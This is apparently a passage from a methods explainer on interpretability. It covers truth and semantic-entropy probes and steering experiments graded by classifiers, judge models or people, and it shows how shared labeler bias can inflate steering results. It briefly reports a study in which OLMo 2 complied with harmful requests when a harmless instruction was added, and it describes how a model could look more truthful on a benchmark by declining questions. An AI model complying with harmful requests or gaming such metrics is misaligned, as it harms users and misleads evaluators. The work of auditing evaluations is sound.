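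A probe meant to detect truth may instead track another concept in the model, such as political leaning. If the probe disagrees with a fact-checker mostly about statements from one party, that doesn't prove the fact-checker is biased. The researcher can test whether the probe's scores depend on politics by rewriting the statements to favor the other party while keeping their truth values the same.

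### Labels from the model's own answers

A *semantic-entropy probe* is trained on labels computed from the probed model's own answers. The researcher has the model answer a question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates how evenly they are spread over the groups. The probe learns to predict this spread from the activations, so the model doesn't have to answer later questions repeatedly.

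The spread, or entropy, is the sum of −p × ln(p) over the groups, where p is the share of answers in a group. If a model gives the museum's opening year as 1923 three times and as 1932 twice, the entropy is −0.6 × ln(0.6) − 0.4 × ln(0.4), or 0.67. The entropy is 0 if all five answers have the same meaning and 1.61 if all five have different meanings.

A program still has to decide which answers mean the same thing, but no one has to decide which are true, so a judge's factual mistakes can't enter the labels. However, the labels measure consistency, so they miss a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

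Fujikawa and Sato compared semantic-entropy probes with two probes trained on a judge's correctness labels. The semantic-entropy probes had the lowest AUC in all 12 combinations of three models and four sets of short questions. Their average AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.85 for a probe of the answer's last token. They scored 0.02 to 0.10 below the better of the two correctness probes.

The comparison favors the correctness probes, because the same judge supplied their training labels and the test labels. They could score higher by learning the judge's biases, while the semantic-entropy probes were not trained on its labels. Some of the gap may also be real, since semantic entropy measures consistency and a consistent answer can be wrong. Human labels for the answers on which the two kinds of probe disagree would show how much each explanation contributes.

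On the long answers from LongFact, the semantic-entropy probes were close to chance, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.58, while the two correctness probes had AUCs from 0.61 to 0.75. Two long answers rarely have exactly the same meaning, so grouping whole answers by meaning is probably a poor way to tell whether any one of them contains an error.

A semantic-entropy probe can still help investigate disagreements. Mallen and colleagues point out that a source of information can be valuable without being more accurate than existing ones, as long as it makes different mistakes. If a judge marks an answer wrong but the model gives it every time, the model may have a stable false belief or the judge may have made a mistake, and checking the answer against a reference can settle which. If the model's answers vary across attempts, the disputed answer is more likely to be a lucky guess or an error the judge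 labeled correctly than a fact the judge missed.

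## What does a steering result show when a classifier also grades the output?

Steering can show whether a model uses the information that a probe reads, which the probe's score can't, because the researcher changes the activations and sees whether the output changes. But the classifier that grades the output is often the same labeler that helped make the steering direction, or a similar one.

### From labels to a grade

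A typical steering experiment has five steps.

1. The researcher collects texts with and without the concept. A labeler decides which is which, or discards texts that don't fit their group.
2. The model processes the texts. The researcher subtracts one group's average activations from the other's, which gives a direction.
3. The researcher picks a layer and a strength, usually by trying several.
4. The model responds to new prompts with and without the direction added to its activations.
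5. A labeler grades both sets of responses, and the difference between the average grades is the steering effect.

A labeler is therefore used in steps 1 and 5. It also affects step 3 if the researcher keeps the steering strength that gets the best grade.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, of which 100 are toxic. Group mentions occur in 40 of the toxic texts and 160 of the harmless ones. A biased classifier flags every text that is toxic or mentions a group, for a total of 260. The same classifier labeled the training texts, so the steering direction mixes toxicity with group mentions. Now suppose only the group-mention part affects the model's output. Subtracting the direction removes the group mentions but leaves the toxic content. The classifier then flags 100 texts instead of 260, even though the number of toxic texts is still 100.

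The table compares this direction with one that makes half of the toxic texts harmless and does not change group mentions. The second classifier flags all toxic texts but only half of the harmless group mentions. We assume the human grades are correct.

| Share graded toxic by | Unsteered | Group mentions removed | Half the toxic texts made harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier that labeled the training texts | 26% | 10% | 23% |
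| A second classifier with some of the same bias | 18% | 10% | 14% |
| People | 10% | 10% | 5% |

When the same classifier labels the training data and grades the steered output, the useless direction scores far higher than the useful one. Grading with a second classifier narrows the gap, but the useless direction still scores higher because the two classifiers make some of the same mistakes. The useful direction scores higher only when humans grade the output independently.

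### Detoxified text, graded again by people

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues used all three grading designs in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They used several methods to make a 1.4-billion-parameter language model less toxic, and scored the results with Perspective. One method removed training documents with high Perspective scores, so Perspective was used both to filter the training data and to grade the output. Another discarded toxic outputs with a separate classifier, which they chose to avoid that overlap. But this classifier was trained on rated comments published by Jigsaw's researchers, so it could easily share some of Perspective's biases. A third method steered the model's activations away from predicted toxicity.

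With the strictest training filter and the output filter combined, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a toxic prompt scored above 0.5 fell from 87% to 8%.

They then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per setting. The average human rating also fell, roughly in line with Perspective's scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But after strong detoxification, people judged most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless, partly because Perspective is known to handle identity terms poorly. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5.

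Detoxification can succeed even when a high share of the remaining flags are false alarms. Suppose a classifier flags 100 toxic and 20 harmless texts, and an intervention removes 95 of the toxic texts and 5 of the harmless ones. The model now writes 95% fewer toxic texts, but 15 of the 20 remaining flags are false. The classifier can no longer measure further progress, because another method could halve the number of flags by eliminating 10 false alarms without making the output any less toxic.

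The human ratings also changed a comparison between dialects. After filtering, Perspective flagged at least one continuation for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of prompts in White-aligned English. People's average toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, with standard errors about as large as the ratings, so they showed no sign of this gap. However, the raters followed an adapted version of Perspective's instructions, so their ratings avoided the classifier's mistakes but still depended on its definition of toxicity.

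A more recent study, *CausalDetox* by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), uses a language model, Vicuna-13B, to write the training texts. The model paraphrased each sentence once in a toxic way and once in a "polite and completely non-toxic way", so the steering direction may contain politeness as well as toxicity. The researchers added this direction at selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens, and graded the output with the classifier Detoxify. For LLaMA-3-8B, the average toxicity score over three datasets fell about 26%, from 0.34 to 0.25.

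Two of the researchers then rated outputs for 60 prompts without knowing which method had produced them. They agreed on toxicity 87% of the time. Their average toxicity rating fell 23%, from 0.240 to 0.184, and fluency fell from 1.89 to 1.79 on a scale from 0 to 2. Wang and colleagues think this confirms the automatic scores. The percentage drops in the human and automatic scores match well, but the human drop amounts to about three outputs in 60. For two independent samples of that size, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.07, which is larger than the difference. The averages are also slightly odd, since 120 yes-or-no ratings can give 0.233 or 0.242 but not 0.240.

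Checking fluency matters more at higher steering strengths. On one dataset, steering twice as many heads at twice the usual strength cut LLaMA's Detoxify toxicity score from 0.475 to 0.011, but a judge model's fluency rating also fell, from 1.47 to 0.45 out of 2. Garbled text contains few recognizable insults, so a researcher who looked only at toxicity would have picked this setting as the best.

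### Judge models as graders

Studies of character traits usually rely on judge models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examines *persona vectors*, directions for traits such as evil or sycophancy. In the study, OLMo-3-7B continues passages about a character called Alex, whom the prompt describes as either cruel or kind. GPT-4.1-mini scores each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard those that fail. The same judge later grades the steered text.

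People agreed with this judge 91% of the time, but the test included only pairs of texts that the judge had scored far apart. This is a fair test of whether the judge can tell obvious malice from obvious kindness. It gives little information about closer cases, which matter when a study compares two steering methods.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also repeated the work with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge at both steps. For each of four traits, the directions obtained with the two judges had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). The judges had little opportunity to change the direction, because the prompts had already sorted the texts and the judges only discarded some. Presenting Alex in a dialogue or a story instead of a description changed the direction much more, with similarities below 0.5.

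Both judges found that all these directions made the text more evil, but they disagreed about which worked best.

| Texts used to make the direction | Average gain, GPT-4.1-mini | Average gain, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 12.8 | 14.1 |
| Stories | 12.2 | 13.5 |
| Dialogues | 9.9 | 19.2 |

The dialogue direction moved from last place to first. The paper describes the two judges' results as the same qualitative pattern, which is true of the basic effect but not of the ranking. DeepSeek's nearly all-or-nothing grading may partly explain the change. Its scores for the dialogue direction on dialogues averaged 47.8 with a standard deviation of 48.8, close to the maximum of 50 that scores of only 0 and 100 would give. The directions also differed slightly between the two runs, which may account for some of the change.

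Steering also affected coherence. Steered text averaged between 56 and 72 out of 100 for coherence, depending on the direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues say that steering largely preserves quality, but they give no unsteered score in that comparison.

In *PERSONA* (2026), three judge models graded text steered toward ten personality traits, and all three rated the traits as stronger as the steering strength increased. The paper concludes that the ratings reflect real properties of the vectors rather than one judge's biases. The agreement makes a bias in a single judge an unlikely explanation, but the judges could still share one, such as giving high extraversion scores to any text full of exclamation marks. The scale can also hide effects. For one trait, GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsteered text 96.1 and the most strongly steered text 95.5, so the scores had almost no room to rise.

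*AxBench* by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) is a larger benchmark, with 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. GPT-4o-mini writes the texts that contain each concept, and a judge model gives each steered response three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so grades of 2, 1 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/1 + 1/1), or 1.2. If any grade is zero, the overall score is zero, so garbled text can't score well however often it mentions the concept.

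The judge's scores also determine the steering strength. Wu and colleagues pick the strength that scores best on half of the instructions and report its score on the other half, so that they don't mistake a lucky result for a good strength. This doesn't correct for the judge's biases, which are the same in both halves. If the judge gives full marks whenever the bridge's name appears, the procedure will favor a strength that inserts the name. The training texts could encourage a direction that does this, because a classifier that only counted words detected the concepts with an average AUC of 0.914, compared with 0.940 for linear probes.

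### Truthful by saying less

One weakness of steering for truthfulness is that a model can avoid false statements by making fewer statements. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, and steering it along a "truthfulness" direction makes it reply "I'm not sure" to half of each group. It then gives 30 correct answers and 20 wrong ones.

The score rises from 60% to 80% if the judge checks only for falsehoods, but falls from 60% to 30% if it counts only correct answers. With refusals excluded, the score stays at 60%. The model has become more cautious but no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

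If the model instead declined 35 of the questions it used to get wrong and only 5 of those it used to get right, it would give 55 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, and its accuracy on the questions it answered would rise to 92%. To tell these cases apart, a study has to report correct, wrong and declined answers separately, and compare them question by question with the unsteered answers.

Hedged answers are harder to count. If asked when the museum from the earlier examples opened, a steered model might answer "probably in the 1920s or 1930s" instead of "1923". The new answer is true, since the museum opened in 1932, but less informative than a year. A lenient judge would record a gain in truthfulness. GPT-5 mini, whose errors in Fujikawa and Sato's audit were mostly on hedged or incomplete answers, might mark it as wrong. If steering turned many correct answers into hedged ones, the measured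 harm could range from none to large depending on the judge.

Refusals are easier to separate. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use a prompt that tells the judge to return "REFUSAL" instead of a trait score when the model clearly refuses to continue, so a refusal doesn't count as the absence of a trait such as evil. A truthfulness judge could also label refusals separately, but it would need another category for hedges.

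A small factual check can miss a substantial error rate. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses directions for roles such as a skeptic to make models less sycophantic, and checks whether two of these directions introduce factual errors. The steered answers matched the unsteered model's on all 16 target facts. An AI graded the answers afterwards, which the paper lists as a limitation. Even with perfect grading, a direction that corrupted 17% of facts would have about a 5% chance of leaving all 16 intact.

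### What a change in behavior adds

Despite these problems, a steering effect is evidence that a direction affects the model's output. A probe score alone can't establish this, because a probe may read information that the rest of the model doesn't use. If adding a direction changes the output, and adding random directions of the same length doesn't, then the later layers respond to that direction in particular, even if the labels were poor. In the invented example, the direction did control group mentions, but the researcher mistakenly called it toxicity.

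Researchers can correct a concept label by grading the steered outputs independently of the classifier. The grader doesn't have to be a person. Sandmann and colleagues graded steered chess moves by whether they solved the puzzle. People usually grade toxicity, and they need to see enough outputs to detect an effect of plausible size.

Controls help show that the effect is specific. When Wang and colleagues steered randomly chosen attention heads, toxicity fell by 2.1%, compared with 30.9% for the heads they had selected. In another control, which is harder to interpret, they shuffled which non-toxic paraphrase was paired with each toxic text, and toxicity returned almost to its unsteered level. But according to their formula, the direction is an unweighted average of differences, so the pairing shouldn't affect it. If the toxic texts have activations of 5 and 7 and the non-toxic ones 1 and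 2, the average difference is −4.5 however they are paired. Something besides the pairing must have changed, perhaps the weight of each pair or the set of texts.

Adding a direction can also produce behavior in a way the model never would by itself. Removing a direction or component is a better test of what the model normally uses. Wang and colleagues switched off their 36 top-ranked heads without any steering, and toxicity fell by 16.4% with little effect on how predictable the text was. This shows that the heads contribute to text that Detoxify classifies as toxic, but not that each head represents toxicity.

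Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, tested a direction by changing the training data. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, OLMo 2 sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. They computed a direction for this change and ranked 378,341 training pairs by their similarity to it. Removing the 30,000 most similar pairs and retraining cut harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead cut harmful responses by 78%. GPT-5-mini graded the responses, and the researchers checked its grades against human labels. Because the retrained models ran without any added vector, the improvement can't be a side effect of pushing activations to unusual values.

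### When steering changes nothing

A direction that fails to steer may still carry information that the model uses. On *AxBench*, linear probes and difference-of-means directions detected concepts almost equally well, with average AUCs of 0.940 and 0.942. But their steering scores were 0.098 and 0.239 out of 2, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

One reason is that the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose the first activation is the concept's strength plus the text's length, and the second is the length alone. A probe reads the concept perfectly by subtracting the second from the first, which gives the direction (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first activation, so its direction is (1, 0). Steering with (1, −1) also lowers the second activation, and the model may behave as though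 the text were shorter. If the average length is the same with and without the concept, the difference of means gives (1, 0).

The failure may also come from the labels. Wu and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders scored only 0.165 at steering, and acknowledged that the features' automatic descriptions were partly responsible. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) instead matched features to the tags that people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. These features steered nearly as well as LoRA, though not as well as prompting. LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights, averaged 0.615 in the original benchmark.

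Better labels don't explain the whole improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and kept only the 50 best matches, and a tag such as "baseball" may be easier to work into a response than many of the original concepts. When Wu and colleagues used their own model-written labels to choose features, the average detection AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. Still, Jørgensen and Hansen's later result shows that the original failure did not reflect a general limit of autoencoder features.

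Steering along a single direction may not be enough to change a model's output. Jia and Mu found no effect from single directions in 11,556 steered generations, but steering with a set of eight changed about a quarter of the continuations that had followed an inserted error.

The grader can also miss a real change. The judges that Chen and colleagues tested usually failed to detect the removal of a hedge such as "may". If a direction made a model drop its hedges and overstate its evidence, those judges would miss most of the effect, and a researcher who relied on them might conclude that the direction did nothing.
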